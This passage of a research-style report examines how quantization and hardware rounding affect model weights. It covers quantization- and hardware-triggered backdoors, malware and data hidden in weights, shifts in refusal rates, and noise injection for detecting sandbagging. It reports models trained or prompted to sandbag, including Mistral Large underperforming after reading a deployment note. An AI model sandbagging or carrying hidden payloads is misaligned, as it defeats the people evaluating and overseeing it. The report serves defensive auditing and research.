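| 4-bit quantization | Up to half a step in each weight | Often most prompts of the targeted kind | A quantized copy, which users can often make themselves |
| Change of GPU, image classifiers | About one part in a million in the example sum | Usually one chosen image, up to about four | The affected GPU and the chosen image |
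| Change of platform, FloatDoor | Small rounding differences | Any prompt for the invisible character, about half of the coding tasks | The affected platform |
| Apple or Nvidia, Weight2Shell | About 10^−39 in the subnormal test | Nearly all of the 38 refusal requests, and one greeting | The affected machine and software |

The size of the difference doesn't determine how many inputs an attack affects. Möller and colleagues leave the hardware differences small and bring a particular image close to the boundary, so their attack affects only a few inputs. Loose and colleagues train the model to enlarge the differences, so their attack can work on any prompt.

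The hardware triggers based on rounding seem more fragile than quantization-activated backdoors. One step of further training removed at least 94% of the backdoors in the image classifiers, while Dong and colleagues' quantization attack still worked most of the time after a full pass of training on a new dataset. The models and tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a user who customizes a downloaded model is more likely to accidentally remove a hardware trigger than a quantization-activated one.

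However, hardware triggers are harder to test for. A user who suspects a quantization-activated backdoor can quantize the model and compare the two versions on one computer. To find a hardware trigger, the user has to run the model on the affected processor, sometimes with the right software and batch size as well. Even then, the image classifiers answer normally unless the tester happens to use the chosen image.

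## How much information weights hold, and where something could be hidden

A model's weights take up a fixed number of bits, but the model doesn't depend equally on all of them. Three quantities matter for judging how much somebody could conceal there:

- **Storage** is the space the weights occupy, which depends only on their number and bit width.
- **Knowledge** is the information a model can bring out in its answers. Researchers give it in bits per parameter, the amount of retrievable information divided by the number of weights.
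- **Spare room** is the number of bits that somebody could overwrite without noticeably harming the model.

Quantization reduces storage by a known amount. Only experiments can show what happens to knowledge and spare room.

### Measuring knowledge with invented people

Ordinary text is a poor basis for measuring how much a model knows, because nobody can say how many bits of fact the text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore used short biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. A program gave each person a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. A model can't work out random values, so it has to store them.

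Random values also have an exact size. Picking one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits. If a trained model gives a person's real university a probability of 1/2, it still lacks 1 bit, so it has learned 7.2. If it gives a probability of 1/300, it has learned nothing. The six attributes come to 47.6 bits per person, and one name out of 160 million possible names takes 27.3 bits. The measure is

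bits per parameter = people × [(27.3 − name loss) + (47.6 − attribute loss)] / number of weights

where each loss is the average number of bits the model still lacks per person. The name loss never reaches zero, because the model can't know whose biography comes next. With a million people, a perfect model would have learned about 55 million bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models based on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with 1 million to 500 million weights. The best models consistently stored 2 bits per weight, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per weight, the facts about the million people would fit in about 27 million weights. Models had to see each fact about 1,000 times in training to reach 2 bits per weight, and they stored about 1 bit per weight when they saw each fact 100 times. After practising with questions about half of the people, the models could also use what they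 had stored to answer most questions about the other half.

The researchers then quantized the trained models with a software package based on GPTQ. The models kept almost all their knowledge at eight bits, but only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter at four bits.

### Why another estimate is higher

Morris and colleagues (2025) estimate that similar models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) cites this figure alongside Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits, as the top of a plausible range. Allen-Zhu and Li count only names and attributes, whereas Morris and colleagues count everything a model has memorized about its particular training text, including details nobody would ask about. They measure this memorization by comparing how well the model predicts its training text with how well it predicts similar unseen text.

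In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) applied both measures to the same kind of model. In sixteen-bit models with about 27 million weights, they found 1.7 bits per parameter when counting facts and just over 3 when counting everything memorized. So most of the gap between the published figures probably comes from differences in what was counted.

### Whether the format causes the loss at four bits

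A 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of knowledge, so the drop to 0.7 isn't mathematically necessary. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might need quantization during training. In that approach, the model computes with rounded weights from the start, and each training step can compensate for rounding errors.

Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested this in September 2026 with invented biographies, giving each model slightly more facts than it could store. The table shows bits per parameter for their models with about 27 million weights. Each ternary weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a scale, so it holds at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The two right-hand columns use different schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. The standard schedule lowers it gradually, while the other keeps it high until the last tenth of training.

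| Weights | Quantized after training | Quantized during training, standard schedule | Quantized during training, late drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (not quantized) | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 1.67 to 1.71 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 0.12 to 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 0 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

At four bits, most of the loss in stored information comes from quantizing after training. Models quantized with plain rounding, AWQ, GPTQ or NF4 all held less than a fifth of a bit, while models trained in the same 4-bit format held six to ten times as much. The format itself also reduces how much a model can hold, since even the best 4-bit result is about 30% below the 16-bit one. This reduction grows quickly below four bits.

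The post-training scores are much lower than Allen-Zhu and Li's 0.7. One possible reason is that Paudel and Sheshappanavar also rounded the first and last layers, which quantization packages often leave alone, to four bits. But even compared with Allen-Zhu and Li's result, quantizing during training preserved more knowledge. It kept up to 71% in the newer experiment, while quantizing after training kept 35% in the older one.

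### A collapse that comes down to one wrong month

Ternary models trained on the standard schedule seemed to fall further behind matching 16-bit models as they got larger. The smallest held 36% as much information as its 16-bit counterpart, and the largest, with 47 million weights, held only 6%. The 27-million-weight models reached about 0.34 bits per parameter, then lost much of that before training ended. Paudel and Sheshappanavar call this knowledge collapse and warn that it barely shows up in ordinary measures of training success.

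Their detailed checks suggest the collapse was less severe than it seemed. In all 11 collapsed models they examined, only the birth month predictions had changed. Predictions for names, cities, and birth days and years were about as good as before. No ternary model ever learned the months, and in the collapsed ones the output layer's weights for month names kept growing, so the models came to assign extremely high probability to wrong months.

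Under the scoring formula, this single failure greatly lowers the score. A blind guess among 12 months gives a loss of 3.6 bits, but one collapsed model's loss on the month was 13.1 bits. The extra 9.5 bits exceed the total of about 5 bits that a healthy ternary model had learned about a person's six attributes. The attribute part of the score therefore falls below zero, and the researchers count it as zero. Only the credit for names remains, about 0.12 bits per parameter, and that model's reported score was 0.122.

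Other results support this. Removing the month from the biographies, or making it predictable from the person's first name, prevented the collapse. Morris and colleagues' measure showed no drop, with 0.57 bits per parameter after a collapse and 0.56 in a model that had not collapsed. Paudel and Sheshappanavar leave open how much knowledge the collapsed models lost. The low scores for quantization after training may have a similar cause, since 0.12 to 0.17 is close to what a model scores for names alone.

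Ternary models held only about a quarter as much information as 16-bit ones, even when the late drop in learning rate prevented the collapse.

### Rare words go first

Ordinary models, which are rarely filled to the limit with random facts, cope better with four bits. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (*Saying, Not Knowing*, 2026) tested 27 publicly available GGUF models, with 350 million to 14 billion weights, on 429 rare English words such as "pusillanimous". They asked each model to use each word in sentences and, separately, to define it. In the popular Q4_K_M format, models with at least a billion weights defined the words about as well as before quantization.

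Q2_K, which uses about 2.6 bits per weight, did much more damage. Models with fewer than 2 billion weights lost 20% to 67% of their correct definitions, while most models above 3 billion lost little (a few files were broken). In the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-weight model lost 67% and the 7-billion-weight model lost 4%.

The small models often went on using words they could no longer define. At full precision, a Granite model with about a billion weights correctly defined a dirge as a mournful song. After quantization to Q2_K, its answer was that "dirge" is not an official English word, yet it still produced the sentence "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". In all eight of the smallest models, performance fell more on rare words than on common ones, but the difference was statistically clear in only six.

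Perplexity predicted this damage poorly. It rose by 45% in one model and 48% in another, but the first model lost 4% of its definitions and the second lost 44%.

Model size affects recall of obscure facts even without quantization. Li put about 1,300 factual questions of varying obscurity to 93 open-weight models, and the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights. This fits the idea that facts take up space in the weights, but it doesn't confirm any particular number of bits, because a model's score predicts its size only to within a factor of about three.

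### A budget for 7 billion weights

For a model with 7 billion weights, the figures come to the following totals, leaving aside the scales that quantized formats also store.

| Quantity | Bits per weight | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Storage at 16 bits | 16 | 14 GB |
| Storage at 8 bits | 8 | 7 GB |
| Storage at 4 bits | 4 | 3.5 GB |
| Knowledge, as Allen-Zhu and Li measure it | 2 | 1.75 GB |
| The same after 4-bit quantization in their test | 0.7 | 0.6 GB |
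| Everything memorized, as Morris and colleagues measure it | 3.6 | 3.15 GB |
| Spare room, if four low-order bits of each 16-bit weight are free | 4 | 3.5 GB |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 1.75 GB is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks. That figure is an upper limit for a well-trained model. A real model holds less because many facts appear fewer than 1,000 times during training, and useless text in the training data can lower the figure further.

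The 3.5 GB of spare room is enough to store a complete 4-bit model with 7 billion weights, so a 16-bit model could in principle carry a second model with the same number of weights in its low-order bits. Whether the second model would go unnoticed depends on how many of those bits are really spare.

### Data in the low-order bits

The low-order bits of a weight are the last digits of its fraction. The example weight of 0.31 has seven fraction bits when stored in bfloat16. Overwriting the last four can produce any of 16 values between 0.2813 and 0.3105, so the weight changes by at most about 9%. The four-bit quantization in the earlier example changes weights by similar amounts, and most large models tolerate that.

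Direct tests come from smaller models. In *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained three networks to sort malicious programs into families, then overwrote the low-order bits of their 32-bit weights with the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Each network had at least 20 spare bits per weight. FP32 and bfloat16 have the same sign and exponent bits, so an FP32 weight with 20 bits overwritten keeps 12 original bits, as does a bfloat16 weight with four overwritten. The assumption of four spare bits was therefore sound for these networks.

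This doesn't hold for every model. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (Agrawal, Jou and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with more kinds of model and found between 14 and 27 spare bits per weight. The lowest figure came from the pre-trained part of InceptionV3, an image network, which needed the other 18 of its 32 bits, more than a bfloat16 weight has in total. None of these models was a large language model, so 3.5 GB remains an informed guess.

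In *EvilModel*, Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) overwrote most of each weight in selected neurons instead of a few bits in every weight. They hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB image classifier, which lost no more than 1% in accuracy after they retrained the rest of the network. When they uploaded some of the altered models to a scanning service, none of its 58 antivirus programs flagged them.

That classifier was far larger than it needed to be to sort pictures of clothes into ten types. A smaller network, the 13.6 MB MobileNet, had less spare capacity. Hiding 2.3 MB in it lowered its accuracy from 72% to 61%, and hiding 7.1 MB reduced it to almost zero.

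Rounding destroys data of this kind. In the example block, all 16 possible values of the altered weight lie between 0.25 and 0.35, so four-bit quantization turns them all into 0.3. Eight-bit quantization maps them to six levels, which preserves part of the data but corrupts it for a program that expects the exact bits. In *EvilModel*, each altered weight carries 24 bits of malware, which can't fit in an 8-bit weight. Wang and colleagues also expected compression to break their method, though they didn't test this.

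Quantized files have some spare room too. The choice to round each weight up or down, which the QuRA attack uses to plant backdoors, could also carry data. It could store at most one bit per weight, or 0.875 GB for 7 billion weights, and many of those choices would harm the model. Data written into the quantized file would not be lost to rounding, because the rounding has already happened.

### Data in the order of the neurons

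A method published in September 2026 leaves the value of every weight unchanged. Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, store data in the order of a network's neurons. If two neurons in a layer swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the layer still computes the same result. Three neurons have six possible orders, so their order can encode a number from 0 to 5. In general,

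hidden bits = log₂ (n!)

for n neurons, where n! is the number of possible orders. In Mistral 7B, a language model with 32 layers, each layer has 14,336 neurons that can change places, which gives about 177,000 bits per layer. Together with a reordering of the values that pass between layers, the total is 5.7 million bits, or 714 KB. That is about 0.005% of the model's size at 16 bits.

Wood and Stringer filled this space with an animated image and recovered it perfectly. The altered and original models agreed on the most likely next token 98.7% of the time. They differed in the remaining cases because the new order changes the sequence of additions, which changes the rounding.

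The paper's scenario assumes that the user doesn't quantize the model. Rounding doesn't move neurons, so the hidden order should survive, but it is harder to read. The published method works out a standard order by comparing the exact weights of different neurons, and rounding can change the outcome of those comparisons. Somebody with the original model could probably still match each rounded neuron to its source and recover the data.

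Shuffling is a more dependable defence. Wood and Stringer reordered the neurons at random so that every one moved, and the image could no longer be recovered. In their tests on a smaller model, shuffling also defeated three older ways of hiding data in weights, which rely on finding the data in particular places. The shuffled model works as well as before.

### Two networks in the same weights

Rearranging weights can also reveal a working network instead of a file. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020), Guo, Wu and Weinberger trained one set of weights for two tasks. The weights perform the ordinary task in their published order and the hidden task when rearranged using a secret key.

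Such a network should withstand rounding better than data in low-order bits, because both tasks use the main digits of the weights. If the visible network still works after rounding, the hidden one probably does too, though this needs testing for each format. Shuffling the neurons should disable the hidden network, since the key would no longer match their order. The two networks also share the weights' capacity, so if each weight can hold 2 bits of knowledge, that limit applies to both tasks together.

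### Data needs a reader, a trained behaviour does not

The hiding places differ in whether they survive rounding and in what it takes to use the contents.

| What is hidden | After 4-bit rounding | What it takes to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Data in low-order bits or overwritten neurons | Lost | A program that extracts it |
| Data in the order of neurons | Order survives, but the published reader may fail | A program that extracts it |
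| A second network with a key | Probably works if the visible network does | A program that rearranges the weights |
| An ordinary backdoor | Often works | An input with the trigger |
| A quantization-activated backdoor | Becomes active | Ordinary use of the quantized model |

A model can't read a file hidden in its own weights. When the model runs, the overwritten bits only make its calculations slightly less accurate. The malware in *EvilModel* does nothing until a separate program on the victim's computer extracts and starts it. Wood and Stringer likewise assume that a small routine runs when the model loads. Users can protect themselves by refusing to run code that comes with a model. An AI agent with access to its own weight file could in theory extract the data, but it would need to know where and how to look.

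A trained behaviour needs no such help, and it can take very little information to store. A backdoor that recognizes a 20-character phrase and responds with a 100-character line involves 960 bits of text, at 8 bits per character. Even at 0.7 bits per parameter, about 1,400 of a model's 7 billion weights could hold that much, though training would normally spread it over many more. Behaviours such as refusing requests or recommending a product may need even less, because the model already has the language skills and only has to learn when to use them.

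New knowledge takes more space, but still not much. A technical manual of a million characters contains at most 8 million bits. At 0.7 bits per parameter, it would occupy about 11 million weights, or 0.16% of the model. The results with rare words suggest that such obscure material would be among the first to be lost when the weights are quantized to two or three bits, especially in a small model, while a simple response that training had strongly reinforced might well remain.

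Low precision therefore limits only large hidden content. A 4-bit file with 7 billion weights can hold at most 3.5 GB, so it has no room for a working model plus a second one of the same size hidden in spare bits. But a file too small to hold a 960-bit backdoor would also be too small to hold a usable model.

An auditor also can't subtract a model's known abilities from its capacity and search the remainder. Nobody has a full list of what a large model knows, and its knowledge isn't stored in separate parts of the weights. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed only the last layer from models that were nearly full, the share of knowledge lost was far larger than that layer's share of the weights.

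## What a test at one precision shows about the deployed model

Most quantized models contain no planted behaviour, and safety tests at full precision are often a reasonable guide to how they behave. But while some 4-bit models refuse harmful requests about as often as the original, others refuse them more than 50 percentage points less often, and ordinary quality scores don't distinguish the two groups.

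### How often quantized models still refuse

Early evidence was fairly reassuring. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) summarizes a 2024 evaluation by Hong and colleagues in which Llama 2 models quantized to four bits or more stayed as fair as before or became fairer. In *LLMCBench* (2024), a benchmark of compression methods, quantized models scored above 95 on the overall measure of trustworthiness, while pruned models scored below that.

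Later tests found larger differences between methods. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 1,067 questions that a cautious model would often decline to answer. Another AI model judged whether each reply was safe.

| Version | Safe replies, Llama-3.1-8B | Safe replies, Mistral-7B |
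|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit, QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit, QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit, AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2-bit, QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Bit width did not reliably predict safety either. The 2-bit AQLM version of Llama gave more safe replies than the 4-bit QuIP# version. Five linguists rated some of the Llama replies by hand and judged 90.6% of the original's replies safe, compared with 90.8% of the QUIK version's and 78.8% of the 2-bit QuIP# version's. Part of the drop for QuIP# came from gibberish and repeated text, which made up 6.3% of the replies, but the share of unsafe replies also rose from 7.4% to 13.5%.

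Kharinaev and colleagues cite Jin and colleagues (2024), who found that truthfulness dropped markedly with GPTQ at two bits, while social biases stayed largely the same.

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) examined six models with up to about 7 billion weights, looking for changes that a quality check would miss. A version counted as a hidden danger if its ordinary answers stayed about as good as before but its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points.

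| Format | Versions tested | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal rate, according to an AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The worst case was a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B. Its refusal rate fell by 68 points while its quality score, which measures similarity to reference answers, rose by 8.5, so a check of quality alone would have missed the drop in refusals.

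The number of hidden dangers depends on the method used to count refusals. The Q3_K_S case is based on a 13.6-point drop, but the AI judge measured no change above 8.2 points in any Q3_K_S version. The larger figure probably comes from a search for refusal phrases. The large drops under AWQ and GPTQ don't depend on the method in this way, because the judge also measured changes of more than 50 points there.

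Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B lost both quality and safety, which suggests that they were bad copies. These conversions sometimes go wrong, so the result doesn't show that AWQ and GPTQ are unsafe methods in general. The models were also small, and the study doesn't show how a model with 70 billion weights would behave.

Most of these tests used English. Al Hakim and colleagues compared five quantization methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and report that safety fell more in Korean and Arabic than in English. Their English results on fairness are mixed, although they conclude that quantization consistently makes models less fair. On StereoSet, a test of stereotyped associations, all five quantized versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored better overall than the original. A second test checks whether a model flags toxic comments equally well for different groups. The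 largest drop on that test was in an AWQ version of Gemma-7B, but another method raised the same model's score by nearly as much.

### Steady averages and changed answers

A quantized model can give different answers from the original even when its average accuracy barely changes. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after quantization. Across six quantization schemes and seven tests, accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

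Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that when a model is wrong, its first and second choices tend to have similar probabilities, so a small disturbance can swap them. In Llama-2-7B, 4-bit GPTQ changed 9.3% of the right answers and 15.3% of the wrong ones on MMLU, where each question has four options. Suppose the model starts with 500 right out of 1,000. About 46 right answers become wrong. About 76 wrong answers change, and if a third of those land on the correct option, about 26 become right. Accuracy falls by only about two points, although about 72 answers have switched between right and wrong.

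The same pattern appears in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), which gathers a much larger set of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, covering models with 1.3 to 405 billion weights. The median share of changed results was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two versions had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of these.

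Such changes matter for safety even when the average stays the same. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of 50 quantized models by Hua and colleagues, in which up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. Responses the model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. A company that has checked its model's replies to 200 sensitive questions can't assume the quantized model will give the same replies, even if the two models have the same overall bias score.

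Changed answers are weak evidence of harm, though, because almost any disturbance changes some answers. A useful test has to distinguish a real shift in the rate from these background changes, which go in both directions.

### Why one conversion changes refusals and another doesn't

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, measured that background with 8-bit copies of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one test, Kaya gave each model a harmful request and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, then let it continue the reply. Only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit models' replies matched the original model's word for word, and 3% to 10% changed from harmful to harmless or the reverse. But the overall rate of harmful replies changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points, which is within the range expected by chance.

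Four-bit rounding did change how often two of the models produced harmful content, but in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of cases after rounding, compared with 18.0% for the original. Llama-3.2-3B showed no such change on that test. A second test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training, and there rounding lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance rate from 45.0% to 34.8%.

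The 4-bit Llama model's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the model seems to have become more wary of the style rather than simply safer. The size of the Qwen result is uncertain. An AI judge's labels gave an increase of 6.2 points, while Kaya's own gave 19.4, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. The judge and Kaya disagreed mostly about replies that the test had cut off after 128 tokens, just as the model was starting to comply.

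The format mattered as much as the bit width. The table shows how much each model's rate changed on the test where it had shifted. Most figures have a margin of error of about 4 points.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit rounding | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| 4-bit rounding | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
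| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | conversion failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

These shifts might occur because refusal is delicate, so that any weight change of this size would push a given model the same way. Or the effect may depend on exactly which weights move up and which move down. To test this, Kaya made full-precision models with artificial errors of the same size as the rounding errors. A "mirror" version reverses the sign of each rounding error, so the background example's 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04 become 0.70, 0.32, −0.14 and 0.08. Other versions shuffle the errors among the weights or replace them with random noise.

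| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirror image of the rounding errors | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The random versions had an average effect close to zero, and reversing the errors seemed to reverse the effect, although neither reversed result is clear on its own. The effect also grew steadily as Kaya scaled up the real errors. These results favour the second explanation, that the particular pattern of errors determines the direction of the effect. The evidence is less clear for Llama, whose three shuffled versions changed compliance by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points. Part of its shift may therefore come from a general sensitivity to errors of that kind.

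If the pattern of errors decides the outcome, two correct conversions of the same model can differ in safety, and studies of different files will get different results. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate 23 percentage points lower than the original's, while Kaya's AWQ version of that model showed no clear change. The two studies used different prompts, so the files may not be the only reason for the difference. Either way, a good result for one file described as "Llama-3.2-3B in AWQ" doesn't show that another file with the same description would do as well.

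Nobody has found a shortcut that reliably replaces testing the model's replies. With errors half the size of those from real rounding, Llama's perplexity on the original model's replies rose by only about 0.5%, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. Kadadekar and Kaya also examined the "refusal direction", a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with refusing. Kadadekar found it almost unchanged in every quantized model examined, including those that had largely stopped refusing. In Kaya's tests, activity along it shifted both in models whose behaviour changed and in models whose behaviour didn't.

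Kadadekar proposes a quick screen based on how much the wording of a model's refusals has drifted. It flagged all ten of the study's dangerous or nearly dangerous versions and cleared about half of the 45 quantized versions. However, Kadadekar chose the screen's features and thresholds using those same versions. The screen also requires the model's replies to harmful requests, and anyone who has collected those can count the refusals directly.

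### Adding noise to expose sandbagging

In the cases so far, the tested model has shown its normal behaviour. If a model is sandbagging, its original score understates what it can do. Randomly changing the weights might reveal this, because an honest model should get worse, while a sandbagging model might improve if the change disrupts whatever holds its score down.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tried this with random noise at about 100 strengths, repeating the whole series five times. Their measure is

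improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

To make models underperform, the researchers told some to answer incorrectly and trained others with a "password lock", so that they did badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large received no instruction to fail, but came across a note saying the developer would not deploy a model that did too well on a maths test.

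| Model and cause of low score | Test | Ratio, normal model | Ratio, underperforming model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, instruction | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B at 8 bits, instruction | MMLU | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, password lock | School maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, password lock | Hazardous knowledge | 1.01 | 3.12 |
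| Mistral Large, developer's note | School maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The ratio was higher for the underperforming model in every case tested. A simple classifier that used only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models it had not seen.

However, a tester could have noticed some of these cases without adding any noise. A score can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 10 means that Phi-3-medium must have scored below 10% without noise, far less than guessing would give. The model was identifying the right answers in order to avoid them.

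In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested the method on harder cases. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, set up a contest in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to identify them. Two of the models were password-locked versions of Llama-3.3-70B. The first team had trained one of these, Cedar, to imitate a weaker model's answers, which made its low scores look genuine.

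After the contest, the researchers added noise to both models. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where they performed normally. The highest was 1.25, for Cedar on two sets of difficult questions. Models that were only instructed to sandbag typically reached about 2.

The gap between 1.094 and 1.038 is statistically clear across many tasks, but it is of little use for judging one model on one task because ratios within each group varied by more than the gap. Even some normal models in the earlier study had higher ratios, up to 1.14 for Llama-3-8B on school maths. Taylor and colleagues conclude that noise is an unreliable detector of sandbagging and can't distinguish it from poor elicitation, where a test fails to bring out a model's full ability because of, for example, an unsuitable prompt.

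Chance alone can produce ratios of this size, because the method keeps the best of many results. Suppose an honest model gets 60 of 100 questions right and a little noise flips 10 of its answers, each equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The score typically moves by about three questions in either direction. The best of 20 independent tries would usually be about six questions above the original, a ratio of 1.1. A longer test would reduce this effect, but testers would have to run each extra question at every noise level.

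Quantization also disturbs the weights, and by a similar amount. The noise level that helped most on MMLU was 0.0012 for Llama-3-8B and 0.0004 for Mistral-7B. Sadhu and colleagues estimated the narrowest gap between NF4 levels in Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar to Llama-3-8B. Their estimate implies that 4-bit rounding moves weights by up to 0.0004 in that gap, and by more where the levels are further apart. A company that tests both the original and the 4-bit version of a model for dangerous abilities could therefore check whether the 4-bit version scores higher.

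An unchanged score would be weak evidence of honesty. Tice and colleagues searched about 500 noisy copies for the best result, while quantization gives only one copy per format, and Kaya's results show that the particular pattern of changes matters. Quantized models can also still sandbag when told to. The Llama-3.1-70B in the table was already an 8-bit model. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), a Q5_K_M version of Llama-3-8B dropped from 38.0% to 21.7% on a ten-option exam when instructed to do badly. This isn't surprising, because the prompt caused the sandbagging and the models could still follow instructions after quantization.

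Sandbagging that comes from training is more like unlearning, because a change to the weights keeps the score low. Four-bit rounding restored much of the knowledge that some unlearned models seemed to have lost, and it might undo a lightly trained password lock in the same way. Many ordinary backdoors survived rounding, which suggests that a strongly trained lock would too.

### Hashes, proofs and online services

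Some kinds of assurance don't rely on test questions, but precision limits them as well.

A user can check a file's hash to confirm that it is exactly the file the developer tested. Quantizing a file changes its hash, even if the conversion was faultless, so users can't check a quantized file against the original's hash. The developer would have to publish a hash for each quantized file it has tested. When a user's software quantizes the model during loading, there may be no quantized file to check, and the user has to rely on the original's hash, the software version and the settings. Even identical files can behave differently on different machines, as CertiK's demonstration with an Apple and an Nvidia processor showed.

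A formal proof can cover every input in a given range, whereas a benchmark covers only the questions it contains. It might establish, for example, that a classifier keeps the same label for a photograph however anyone changes the brightness of its pixels within set limits. But the proof holds for particular weights and particular rules of arithmetic. If it assumes exact arithmetic, it doesn't allow for the small rounding errors of real processors, which can change the label of an image close to the decision boundary. A margin can close this gap. If the correct category leads every other by more than m, and rounding can move each score by at most e, the label is safe as long as

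m > 2 × e

Quantizing the weights makes e far larger. With a step size of 0.1, each weight can move by up to 0.05, so a neuron that adds up 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, could be wrong by up to 205. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 2, but a proof has to cover the worst case. A proof about the full-precision network is unlikely to extend to the quantized one, so it makes more sense to prove the property directly for the quantized weights, using the arithmetic of the machine that will run them.

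Customers of an online service usually can't hash the model file or choose its format, so they can only examine the answers. If even 8-bit rounding changes the wording of most replies, as it did in Kaya's test, a customer with a copy of the original model could soon spot a difference. They couldn't tell what caused it, because a different processor or a different mix of requests in the batch can also change the output. To learn whether safety has changed, the customer would need to measure refusal rates over many prompts, and repeat the measurement periodically in case the operator changes the model.

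### Testing the version people use

The simplest solution is to run the safety tests on the quantized model itself, with the software and settings that people will use. The original doesn't need testing if the aim is only to find out whether the quantized model is safe enough. A company that uses one format has to run its tests once, and again whenever it changes the format or the settings.

Some evidence is too expensive to collect twice, such as weeks of attempts by experts to misuse a model. A company may then want to show that the quantized model is close enough to the original for the old results to apply. Singh sets out how many questions this takes. The company first chooses a margin, the largest difference it would accept. If the two versions really have the same average, the number of questions that gives an 80% chance of confirming this is about

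questions = 6.18 × share of results that change / margin²

The share of changed results matters because each change adds randomness to the comparison. The table uses shares of 12%, the median in Singh's collection, and 18%, roughly what Kaya found for two 4-bit models when the start of the reply was forced.

| Accepted difference | Questions needed if 12% of results change | Questions needed if 18% change |
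|---|---|---|
| 5 points | about 300 | about 450 |
| 2 points | about 1,900 | about 2,800 |
| 1 point | about 7,400 | about 11,100 |

Collecting a few thousand short replies takes little effort when a program can mark them. Tests that people mark by hand (Kaya labelled 800 replies), or in which an agent works for hours on each task, will often be too small to achieve a margin of 1 or 2 points.

Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims, from research papers, model pages and software documentation, that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None specified a margin in advance or included the individual results needed to check it, so readers have little basis for judging whether the claims are true.

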